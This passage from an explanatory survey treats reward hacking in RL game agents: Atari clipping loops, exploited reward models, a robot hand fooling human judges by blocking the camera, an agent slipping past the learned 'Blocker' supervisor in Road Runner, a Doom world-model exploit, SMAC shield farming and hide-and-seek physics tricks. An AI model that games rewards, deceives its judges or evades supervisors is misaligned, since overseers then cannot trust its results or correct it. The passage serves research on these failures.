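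However, the agents were trained on discounted rewards, each clipped to between −1 and 1, much as in the early DeepMind experiments, rather than on that score. Under those conditions, a steady supply of small bonuses can be worth more than a large reward that takes a long time to reach. The final score therefore doesn't show whether an agent failed to find a better strategy or correctly preferred the loop.

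The effect of clipping is clearest in Bowling. A person tries to knock down all the pins with one ball, and a perfect game scores 300. With clipping, an agent receives the same reward of 1 for a large gain in score as for a single pin. Toromanoff and colleagues report that the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and to knock the pins down one by one. Rainbow-IQN averaged 29.4 points after 10 million frames of training and 29.9 after 200 million, while random play scores about 23.5. The agent may have been earning close to the maximum clipped reward even though its score barely improved with more training.

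Clipping may also have contributed to the failure in Kangaroo, where the agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. Advancing might bring a larger reward, but clipping would reduce it to one point, the same as an easy reward.

Removing clipping can distort play in the opposite direction. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues left the rewards at their full size, their agents concentrated on the most valuable events, sometimes at the expense of the game's main objective. In Space Invaders, the best agent hit the mother ship every time it crossed the top of the screen. In Alien, the agent picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where enemies appear, to collect points for each new one, but it could not tell when the invincibility had run out. These agents pursued the points that the game awards, whereas the Bowling agent pursued a quantity that the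 researchers had created to keep training stable. Toromanoff and colleagues suggest rescaling large rewards while preserving their order, so that training stays stable and a strike still counts for more than a pin.

In Riverraid, shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, but collecting it lets the player continue. The agents shot the containers and soon ran out of fuel, a failure that involved neither a loop nor clipping. A human player knows what fuel is for, but an agent can't immediately learn this from the score.

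### How good is a superhuman score?

Researchers usually report Atari results on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the score of a human tester from the early DQN work. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that this tester was closer to a beginner than an expert. They collected human world records for 58 of their 61 games, and the median record was about 4,400% on this scale. Rainbow's median was about 200%, above the tester's level but far below the human records.

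They therefore replaced the tester with the record holder:

s = (a − r) / |w − r|

Here a is the agent's score, r is the score of random play and w is the world record. For Q\*bert, random play scores about 189 points, the human tester 13,455 and the record holder 2,400,000. The network that exploited the bug averaged 263,242 points, which is 1,983% on the usual scale and 11% on the new one. Even a successful run scored nearly a million points, well below the human record.

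The new scale is part of SABER, a standard set of rules for Atari experiments. Agents play with sticky actions at a probability of 0.25, have access to all 18 joystick actions and get no signal when they lose a life. An episode has no time limit in principle, but it stops after 100 hours or after 5 minutes without reward. Earlier studies stopped play after 5 or 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good agent never dies, the score under such a limit mostly measures how long the researchers let the agent play. Human players had set their records over several hours.

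Under these rules, the median score was 2.83% for Rainbow and 3.13% for Rainbow-IQN. In half of the games, even the better agent covered about 3% or less of the distance from random play to the record. Rainbow beat the record in three games and Rainbow-IQN in four. In some of these games, the agent was still gaining points after 100 hours, and Toromanoff and colleagues capped its score at 200% of the record.

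The rules of the experiment affected the results about as much as the choice of agent did. With a 30-minute limit, the originally published Rainbow scores had a median of 4.20% on the new scale. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow following the recommendations of Machado and colleagues, the median fell to 2.61%. That drop is nearly as large as the gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same rules.

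In Asterix, the score counter returns to zero on reaching one million, and the emulator reports this as a reward of −1,000,000. One agent's recorded scores rose to a million and then fell to apparently random values below it, although the agent was playing almost perfectly and passing a million many times before dying. A weaker agent that never reached the limit could therefore appear better. The stronger agent kept passing a million partly because training clipped its rewards, so a loss of a million counted as a loss of 1. Toromanoff and colleagues found the same fault in Video Pinball and Defender, and recommend ignoring any reward below −1,000, since none of the 61 games normally produces one.

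Comparing agents with human world records makes it harder to mistake mediocre play for expert play, but SABER still ranks agents by score. If it included CoastRunners, the boat in the lagoon would rank above one that won the race with fewer points.

### Atari after SABER

Soon afterwards, *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the usual human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set with a single group of settings. The best earlier agents had beaten it on 51 or 52. In most of the remaining games, the first reward takes hundreds of actions to reach, or rewards come long after the actions that earned them. In Skiing, for instance, the player learns only at the end of a run how much time each missed gate has added.

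Agent57 learns 32 policies with a shared network design. Each has its own discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and its own level of extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A reward 500 steps away keeps less than 1% of its value with a discount factor of 0.99, and 95% with 0.9999. Before every episode, a separate part of the program chooses one of the policies, favouring those that have recently earned the highest undiscounted game scores. Agent57 can therefore switch to policies that give more weight to distant rewards when those policies score higher.

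Badia and colleagues acknowledge that the human baseline may underestimate what people can do, citing Toromanoff and colleagues. Badia and colleagues' result is still strong evidence of progress on the problem seen in Bank Heist and Kangaroo, where an agent settles for small rewards and misses larger ones. Exploration and patience help an agent leave a loop when other ways of playing score higher, but they don't help in CoastRunners because the agent had already found the higher-scoring way to play.

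## Atari and Doom agents that exploited a learned model

One remedy OpenAI suggested for CoastRunners was to have people judge the agent's driving. Nobody can watch every step of a training run that lasts millions of steps, so researchers collect judgements on a small sample and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict the rest. Other researchers have trained networks to take over from a human supervisor, or to imitate a whole game. The agent then learns from the network's output, and some agents have found situations where that output is wrong.

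### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on seven Atari games without using the score as a reward. Instead, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's play and, for each pair, chose the better clip, called a tie, or skipped the pair.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of play. To predict the choice between clips A and B, it adds up the numbers in each clip to get the totals R_A and R_B. The predicted probability is

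P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If the totals are 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Totals of 12 and 11 give the same result, because only the difference matters. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss. For each comparison, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B. The network gradually learns to give higher numbers to the kinds of moments that appear in preferred clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the effect of a single mistaken answer.

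The agent plays, people compare clips of its recent play, and the reward model trains on their answers, all at the same time. For each Atari game, people made 5,500 comparisons, which took roughly five hours and covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. In the racing game Enduro, the agent outperformed one trained on the real score with the same algorithm, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. Language models can also make the comparisons, as one did for a NetHack agent described later, and they now judge the work of some software agents.

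### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues tested whether people need to keep giving feedback by running a version in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training. A program that knew the real score made these comparisons, so human error played no part. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

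Christiano and colleagues explain that an agent's play changes as it learns, so a reward model trained only on early play captures only part of the true reward. In Pong, the model penalized losing a point but gave little reward for winning one, probably because a beginner loses many points and wins few. This gave the agent much the same incentive as Murphy's program in Tetris, and its best outcome was a rally that never ended.

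OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, describes a different kind of failure in a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. The robot placed its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging the clips into thinking it was holding the object. The reward model may have predicted the judges' answers well. More comparisons of the same kind would have reinforced the trick, because people would have kept approving it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth.

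### Frozen reward models

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of continued feedback in nine games. The agents first imitated recordings of a human player, then learned from a reward model. In most of the experiments, a program compared clips of play according to the real game score.

After training, the researchers stopped updating the reward model from each game's most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original ones in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the game score collapsed.

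Ibarz and colleagues chart the scores of these new agents without giving exact figures. They do give the average scores from runs with continued feedback:

| Game | Human player | Reward model with continued feedback | Same algorithm with the real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |

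The frozen reward models therefore had some use. Similar models had supported reasonable play while they were still receiving corrections, and in Private Eye the agents trained on them even beat those trained on the real score.

One weakness of the models was the timing of their rewards. A clip lasts 25 of the agent's steps, or about 1.7 seconds, and the formula uses only the clip's total, so a comparison doesn't show which step earned the points. Ibarz and colleagues found that the models tracked the real score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and that agents could exploit badly timed rewards. For example, if a model gave credit for approaching a treasure as well as for taking it, an agent could approach and retreat indefinitely, like the boat that shuffles back and forth on one arrow tile.

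The comparisons also gave little information in some games. Points are rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so in many pairs neither clip scored and the result was a tie. Comparisons also don't show the size of a reward, since a clip that scores 100 points and a clip that scores 11 are both simply preferred to one that scores 10.

### Why continued feedback helped

In the normal procedure, training ran for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps each. After every round, the program compared random clips from the agent's latest play, and the reward model trained on the enlarged collection of comparisons. If the agent had started exploiting a loophole, clips of that behaviour would appear in the new comparisons and lose to clips of better play.

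This took only 6,800 comparisons, with 500 made before the first round and 6,300 spread over the rest of training at a decreasing rate. By Ibarz and colleagues' formula for that rate, each round added about 50 comparisons at the start and 5 at the end. Even five are likely to include a common loophole. If the agent spends half its time on one, three quarters of random pairs will include at least one clip of it. Together, the comparisons covered at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps, or 0.7%.

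Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. With continued feedback, the game score sometimes fell temporarily while the predicted reward rose, especially when the researchers added mistakes to the comparisons.

Their experiments with real people were less encouraging. In Pong and Breakout, people gave more weight to hitting the ball than to scoring points, so missing the ball was sometimes worthwhile because the restart offered an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, people marked down clips in which the character died, although the game itself doesn't penalise death, and the agent became passive. These agents received feedback throughout training, but continued feedback can only correct a reward model's errors in predicting the judge, not the judge's own mistakes about what to reward.

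### A learned supervisor in Road Runner

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained a network called the Blocker to block an agent's actions. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched a slowed-down Atari game and stepped in whenever the agent was about to cause what the researchers had defined as a catastrophe. Each time, a safe action replaced the one the agent had chosen, and the agent received a penalty. The Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over for the rest of training.

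In Road Runner, the player is a bird that collects seed while running from a coyote. Saunders and colleagues defined losing a life on level 1 as a catastrophe. They already knew that agents tend to exploit the game's score by dying at a precise moment, which lets the bird repeat part of level 1. The agent earns more points there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. The researchers call this a local optimum that would never trap a human player, so the agent was stuck in the sense used earlier, and it was also playing in a way that nobody wanted.

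The first version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the agent found another form. It moved along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The bird looks different there, which presumably caused the Blocker to miss the danger. The agent could find this gap without knowing anything about the Blocker, because random exploration led it to try many ways of dying and the extra points reinforced one that the Blocker let through.

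The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from one every 500 frames to one every 10,000. Without any supervision, the rate was one every 200 frames.

A learned supervisor can be reliable when its task is simple. In Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. The learned supervisor, called the Blocker, prevented every catastrophe, even with an agent that had previously earned rewards for causing them.

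The amount of human work depends on how often catastrophes come up while the person is watching:

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per frame and 166 frames per example. An agent that had already learned to avoid the bottom of the screen would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so collecting 120 examples from it would take about 110 days.

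### Training inside an imitation of Doom

A network can also replace the game. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, used a version of the shooter Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs thrown by monsters across a room. The reward is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the player survives more than 750 steps on average over 100 attempts.

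The system had three parts, which the researchers trained one after another:

1. A network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers, using 10,000 episodes of random play.
2. A second network, the world model, learned from the same episodes to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die.
3. An evolutionary search set the 1,088 parameters of a small controller, which chose the player's moves.

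In the third stage, the world model replaced Doom. It generated each moment from the one before, and the controller's score was how long it survived in this simulation.

In early experiments, the controller found movements that kept the monsters from firing in some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it disappear by moving a certain way. Nothing like this is possible in Doom. The controller also received the world model's memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state. They don't report this controller's score in the real game, but they explain that such strategies fail there, usually because they lead to situations unlike those in the world model's training data.

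Murphy's program searched in an emulator that ran the game's own code, so it could exploit only bugs in the real game. The Doom controller exploited errors that existed only in the learned model. Dharna and colleagues therefore class the Doom case as an environment flaw and the robot hand as a reward flaw.

### Temperature

Ha and Schmidhuber made the errors harder to exploit by adding randomness. Their world model gives probabilities for several possible futures, such as one where a monster fires and one where it waits, and then picks one at random. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the pick is. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one.

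If the model gives a monster a 10% chance of firing at τ = 1, the chance rises to about 16% at τ = 1.3. It falls to about 1% at τ = 0.5 and to less than one in a billion at τ = 0.1.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and then tested it in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived, with the standard deviation:

| Temperature in training | Score in the imitation | Score in Doom |
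|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the learned model never fired, whatever the controller did. The controller therefore got a nearly perfect score there without learning to dodge, and in Doom itself it did slightly worse than random play. This is a separate problem from the controller making fireballs disappear, which required particular movements.

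At a temperature of 1.15, the controller survived longer in Doom than in the learned model, where fireballs were less predictable than in the real game. It also beat the top public leaderboard score of 820. At 1.30, the model became so difficult that the controller learned less, although its results varied less between attempts.

The extra randomness works somewhat like sticky actions in Atari, because it makes strategies that depend on an exact response from the game unreliable. It doesn't correct the world model, and the right amount isn't obvious in advance. Scores in the imitation were highest at a temperature of 0.10, and Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in Doom to find that 1.15 worked best there.

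For harder games, they proposed a cycle in which the trained controller plays the real game, the world model learns from the new recordings, and the controller trains again. This resembles updating a reward model with continued feedback. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a recent robotics system that uses this cycle because a fixed simulator fails most often in the situations a changed policy visits.

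### Why optimisation finds the errors

A model's prediction for a strategy is the strategy's true value plus an error. An agent that looks for the highest prediction will therefore favour strategies with large positive errors, even if the model is right on average.

Suppose that familiar strategies, similar to those in the training data, are all worth 10 points, and that the model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 1. Unfamiliar strategies are worth only 2 points, but the errors on them have a standard deviation of 5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest predictions will on average be:

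| Strategies of each kind the agent considers | Highest prediction, familiar | Highest prediction, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| 10,000 | 13.9 | 21.3 |

An agent that considers only a few strategies will usually choose a familiar one worth 10 points, while a thorough search will almost always lead it to choose an unfamiliar one that it expects to be worth more than 20 points but is actually worth 2.

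Language models trained on a reward model show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a second, fixed reward model to represent the true reward. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the true reward rose and then fell as training moved the language model away from its starting point.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* formally links errors in a reward to errors in a model of a game. By analogy with Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, a world model is exploitable if one policy ranks above another in the model but below it in the real game. The paper proves that for any such pair of policies, a second reward exists that reverses their order within the real game, so every case of exploitation has a matching case of reward hacking, but not every case of reward hacking has a matching case of exploitation.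 Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies also protects less against exploitation than against reward hacking, because a useful and unexploitable world model may still not exist.

Exploitation may be mild if the agent relies on the model for only a few steps at a time. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested an agent that plans a short way ahead and replans at every step. On a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, the agent's predicted and actual returns differed little across three training runs, with ten test episodes each.

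Another approach is to correct the model where it is least certain. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) uses the same preference formula as Christiano and colleagues, but to train a world model instead of a reward model. The judge chooses the more realistic of two clips rather than the more successful one. A judge looking for success might prefer a clip in which a faulty maze model lets the agent take a shortcut through a wall. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons focused on uncertain areas raised the share of moves that the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%. The same number of comparisons without that focus raised it to 93.2%. The judge in these experiments was a program that knew the true rules, so the results don't establish how well people would do.

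## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and hide-and-seek

In a game with an opponent, the value of a strategy depends on what the other side does. An opponent can punish a bad habit that the scoring doesn't penalize, but it also gives the agent more to exploit. The main cases date from 2017 to 2019 and come from the commercial strategy games StarCraft II and Dota 2 and from a simulated game of hide-and-seek.

### Flying buildings in StarCraft II

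In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build bases and raise armies at the same time, and a player wins by destroying all of the other's buildings. DeepMind and the game's developer, Blizzard, jointly turned the game into a research environment, described in *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017). The environment offers two rewards. One gives +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, which the researchers describe as the reward they really care about. The other is the Blizzard score, which adds up a player's resources, upgrades, units and buildings.

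Researchers trained StarCraft II agents with three neural network designs against the game's easiest computer opponent. Both sides played as Terrans, a race whose buildings can fly. Games that lasted 30 minutes ended in a tie.

No agent learned to win a game. The most successful of those trained on wins and losses avoided constant defeat by lifting its buildings and moving them out of range, where the weak opponent had trouble destroying them before time ran out. The agent had the same incentive to avoid finishing as Murphy's program in Tetris, but it used an ordinary feature of the game. Vinyals and colleagues don't describe how they noticed the trick, though ties would have stood out in a record of constant losses.

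A win would still have earned more than a tie, so the reward matched what the designers wanted. The agent was stuck at a tie, the best result it could reach. Vinyals and colleagues left the behaviour unpatched and took it as a sign of how hard the full game is, especially for agents that cannot learn from recordings of human play.

Most StarCraft II agents trained on the Blizzard score kept their first workers mining and built nothing else. Turning resources into a unit leaves the score unchanged, and losing the unit lowers it, so an agent early in training sees no benefit in building. Extra workers raise the score only later. In a smaller test that rewarded the resources collected in a fixed time, a professional-level player averaged 7,566 points and the best agent 3,978. The agents that only mined were therefore probably scoring lower than they could have, as well as failing to win. A better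 learner might have earned those points and still not attacked, because the score can rise whether or not the opponent is losing.

### Letting enemy shields recover

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark made up of small battles in StarCraft II. Each unit on one side is controlled by a separate agent that sees only what is near the unit, and together the agents must beat an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. The 14 battles range from two units against one to two against 64. A battle that reaches its time limit counts as a defeat, which rules out the kind of tie secured earlier with flying buildings.

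The designers wanted agents to win as many battles as possible. Since agents rarely win at first, the default reward also gives points for damage, plus 10 for each kill and 200 for winning the battle. The program then scales these numbers down so that a team can earn at most about 20 per battle.

Protoss units have shields, which take damage before the unit's health and recharge if nobody attacks for a while. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the designers had rewarded damage to shields as well as to health. The agents learned to leave Protoss units alive when they could have killed them, wait for the shields to recharge, and damage them again.

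Suppose that the only enemy has 100 points of health and a shield of 50, and that agents earn 1 point for each point of damage plus the two bonuses. Without regeneration, the total can never exceed 150 + 10 + 200 = 360. If the shield comes back k times and the agents strip it each time before winning, they earn 360 + 50k:

| Times the shield regenerates | Total if the agents then win | Total if they only ever damage the shield |
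|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 50 |
| 1 | 410 | 100 |
| 7 | 710 | 400 |
| 100 | 5,360 | 5,050 |

After seven regenerations, agents that never reduce the enemy's health have more points than agents that win at once. Their total has no upper bound unless a time limit restricts how many regenerations fit into the episode.

Discounting makes the trick less attractive. Once the shield is down, finishing off the enemy is worth another 310 points. Waiting n steps for the shield to return raises that to 360 but delays it. If the points arrive all at once, waiting pays when

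360γⁿ > 310

Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99, so waiting would increase the return if the shield recovered within 14 steps. Without the 200-point bonus for winning, the limit would be 37 steps, so a large bonus weakens the exploit but doesn't remove it.

Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit but don't describe the change. Subtracting points as a shield regenerates would work, because each cycle would then earn 50 points and lose 50, as it would under potential-based shaping, and the total couldn't exceed 360. SMAC also offers a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, with nothing for damage.

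The evidence for this case is Samvelyan's recollection, which includes no figures and doesn't cover how the team noticed the behaviour. The 2019 paper doesn't mention the behaviour.

### Handing the battle to the game's own AI

Agents in SMAC found another exploit even when they were rewarded only for wins and losses. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues about the first experiments without shaping rewards. The rewards were rising, and the researchers believed that the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at what the units were doing, they found that the units had learned to run out of the area where the agents could control them. StarCraft II's built-in AI then took over and fought for them.

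The reward correctly measured victory, so the flaw was in the environment. These victories would also have counted as successes under the benchmark's main measure, the share of battles won.

Later results from Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that a team of half-trained agents could do better by giving up control to a competent script than by making its own decisions. They tested a simple script that sends the whole team to attack the nearest enemy until it dies. In one of the easier battles, the script won 90% of the time, while two of the learning algorithms won 75% and 43%.

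The designers fixed the exploit by stopping the built-in AI from taking over at the boundary. In the ordinary game, an idle unit also fights back automatically when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues removed this smaller form of help by giving the agents modified units that do nothing without an order, but left the enemy's units unchanged. *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* (2025) still used battles from SMAC.

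### Shaping rewards in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building. A match lasts about 45 minutes, during which an agent makes about 20,000 decisions. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that learned by playing against itself. It played 80% of its training games against its latest version and the rest against older versions. In April 2019 it beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

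OpenAI Five learned from a long list of shaping rewards. The team wrote the list at the start of the project, based on what its members knew about the game, and made only minor changes later. These are some of the entries:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | 6 |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
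| Dying | −1 |

The negative reward for a kill offsets part of the gold and experience that the kill brings, which the program rewards separately.

This list of rewards looks easier to exploit than the one in SMAC. Before any adjustments, destroying a barracks earns more than winning, and collecting 834 gold earns a hero as much as a victory. Berner and colleagues modelled the rewards loosely on potential-based shaping but acknowledge that its guarantees don't apply. For instance, a hero keeps the reward for gold after spending or losing it.

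However, the program adjusts the rewards to make it harder to gain from collecting points without winning. It subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's reward, so if all ten heroes gather gold at the same rate, none of them is rewarded for it. The Blizzard score in StarCraft II has no such correction, so both players can raise their scores by mining without fighting. In Dota 2, a team is still rewarded for gathering gold faster than its opponents, but that also helps it win.

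The program also multiplies every reward except the one for winning by

0.6^(T/10)

where T is the number of minutes since the game began. After 45 minutes the factor is about 0.10, so a barracks is worth 0.6 points and a win is still worth 5. Berner and colleagues introduced this factor because heroes grow so powerful that late rewards would otherwise dominate the training. It also limits what a team can gain by prolonging a game. A team that outscored its opponents at a constant rate for ever would collect only about twice as much as ten minutes at the full rate would bring.

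The shaping rewards helped but were not essential. In a smaller experiment, Berner and colleagues trained an agent on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly but reached a rating of 155, on a scale where a hand-written program scores about 100 and the version that beat OG scores about 254. It was weaker in the opening but had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

Berner and colleagues think the shaping rewards probably influenced how OpenAI Five played, and describe its habits mainly from human opponents' comments. Early versions sought large group fights and couldn't recover if the other team avoided them. The final version moved its heroes around the map more than people do, attacked with badly injured heroes and readily used up resources. It won while playing this way, so these habits resemble AlphaGo's move 37 more than the boat circling in the lagoon.

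OpenAI let the public play Dota 2 against OpenAI Five for four days to find out whether unusual tactics could beat it reliably. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games and lost the other 42 to 29 teams. OpenAI counted the 3,140 games that human players abandoned as wins for OpenAI Five. Without those games, it won 99.0%.

### Superhuman speed

DeepMind announced an early version of AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, in January 2019. It beat two professional players five games to none each, according to InfoQ's *DeepMind's AI Defeats Top StarCraft Players* (2019). Critics complained that it had physical advantages over its opponents, such as seeing the whole field of play at once, whereas a person has to move a camera around.

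StarCraft players have to direct many units quickly, and they measure their speed in actions per minute (APM). Vinyals and colleagues put the usual human range at 30 to 300 APM, with professionals often exceeding 500 for short periods. They set their own 2017 agents to act about 180 times a minute. They also noted that reading the positions of all visible units directly from the game, without using its camera, counts as cheating in comparisons with people.

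AlphaStar's ability to act faster than a person was not reward hacking, because DeepMind wanted it to win and it won by playing the game. But its victories over people are good evidence of better strategy only if both sides play under similar physical limits.

DeepMind's researchers largely accepted this. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* explains that the game was designed with human limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes the game. The later version of AlphaStar therefore acts with a delay, has to move a camera, and has its actions capped so that its peak rates stay well below those of human players. DeepMind's October 2019 post *AlphaStar* describes these limits as stronger than before. Under them, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, according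 to DeepMind's researchers in PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster*.

A cap on actions per minute (APM) doesn't settle the argument, because people make many redundant clicks. Readers commenting on Young's article *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II* pointed out that a top player's APM is much higher than the number of useful actions they take per minute. A program that wastes few clicks could therefore get more done than a person, even at a lower APM.

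Reaction time was also a question for OpenAI Five, which observes Dota 2 only on every fourth frame and whose actions take effect four frames later. It therefore reacts to an event after five to eight frames, or 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a person in a laboratory test. Berner and colleagues add that a person probably reacts more slowly in a real match. The program also receives all the visible information at once, while a person has to click through the map and menus, but Berner and colleagues don't believe this seriously distorts the comparison.

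AlphaStar was also trained differently from the StarCraft agents that never won. It first learned to imitate human games, and according to Berner and colleagues, it used statistics from human games to guide decisions such as the order of buildings. It then played in a league whose members trained to beat particular groups of other members. An agent that only kept its buildings out of reach would probably not have succeeded for long against opponents that were learning to beat it.

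### From forts to box surfing

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with boxes, ramps and walls. Each team has one to three members. An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and neither team earns a reward. After that, the hiders get +1 at each step if no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise. The seekers get the opposite.

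Agents can grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. They get no reward for handling objects, so they learn to do so only if it helps them hide or seek.

In the first versions, the playground had no edge. Hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards for ever, holding the wall between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. Neither Baker and colleagues nor Dharna and colleagues describe how the team noticed this, though such a one-sided result would be easy to spot in the rewards. The researchers enclosed the playground and added a 10-point penalty, enough to cancel ten steps of successful hiding, for an agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square.

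With the limits in place, the two teams went through six stages:

| Approximate episodes of training | New strategy |
|---|---|
| Start | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts |
| 110 million | Hiders move the ramps to the edge and lock them there |
| 380 million | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the forts |
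| Later | Hiders lock every box before they build |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps, but the seekers then learned a strategy the researchers called box surfing. They dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort, which they could then enter from above.

A person can't move a box along the floor by standing on it and walking. The person's feet push the box backwards as hard as the box pushes the person forwards, and if the person holds on to the box, these forces cancel. In the simulation, an agent moves because the program applies a force directly to its body, even when it isn't touching the ground. Nothing receives an equal push in the other direction. Grabbing the box ties the agent to it, so the force moves both. If the agent has mass m, the box has mass M and the force is F, then without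 friction they accelerate at

a = F / (m + M)

With realistic legs, the net force on the pair would be zero.

The researchers tracked the stages by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and how many objects the agents locked. Surfing increased box movement only slightly, so the researchers probably recognised it from recordings. Rewards would have been a poor guide to the stages, because the hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock all the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock everything.

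### Ramps pushed through walls

Hiders also learned to remove ramps from the playground by exploiting the simulator's contact physics, according to an OpenAI explanation quoted by Dharna and colleagues. If they pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle, it went through the wall and the seekers couldn't get it back. OpenAI doesn't say in the explanation how the team noticed, but the missing ramps would be obvious to anyone watching a recording.

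The explanation also doesn't include the calculations, but the general weakness is well known. A physics simulator advances in small time steps. When two objects overlap at the end of a step, the simulator applies a force to separate them. A hard push at an awkward angle can drive an object so far into a wall that this force fails to return it to the correct side.

Hiders protect a fort better by removing ramps than by locking them, because seekers can still climb a locked ramp to get onto a box and surf. Without any ramps, seekers could not climb into the fort from a ramp or surf in on a box.

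The team responded differently to these two exploits than to the endless running. Box surfing stayed in the main experiment and became one of the six stages. Baker and colleagues don't report a patch for the ramps in that experiment, although a simpler version of the playground has a penalty for taking objects outside. They present the six stages as evidence that competition produces increasingly complex skills, but they also list surfing among the unwanted behaviours that future environments should prevent. Surfing served the seekers' goal, and was unintended only in that the designers wanted strategies that would make sense in the physical world.

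### Why competition keeps producing exploits

An agent alone in a fixed environment can settle on a strategy once nothing nearby scores better. In hide-and-seek, every improvement by one team lowers the other team's reward and changes which strategies are worth learning. Suppose that the seekers can see a hider for a share p of the steps that count. Their average reward per step is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. With invented values of p, surfing is a poor choice against hiders who run and a very good one against hiders in a fort:

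| What the hiders do | Reward for chasing on foot | Reward for surfing | Gain from surfing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run away | 0.6 (p = 0.8) | 0.2 (p = 0.6) | −0.4 |
| Build a fort and lock the ramps | −0.9 (p = 0.05) | 0.2 (p = 0.6) | 1.1 |

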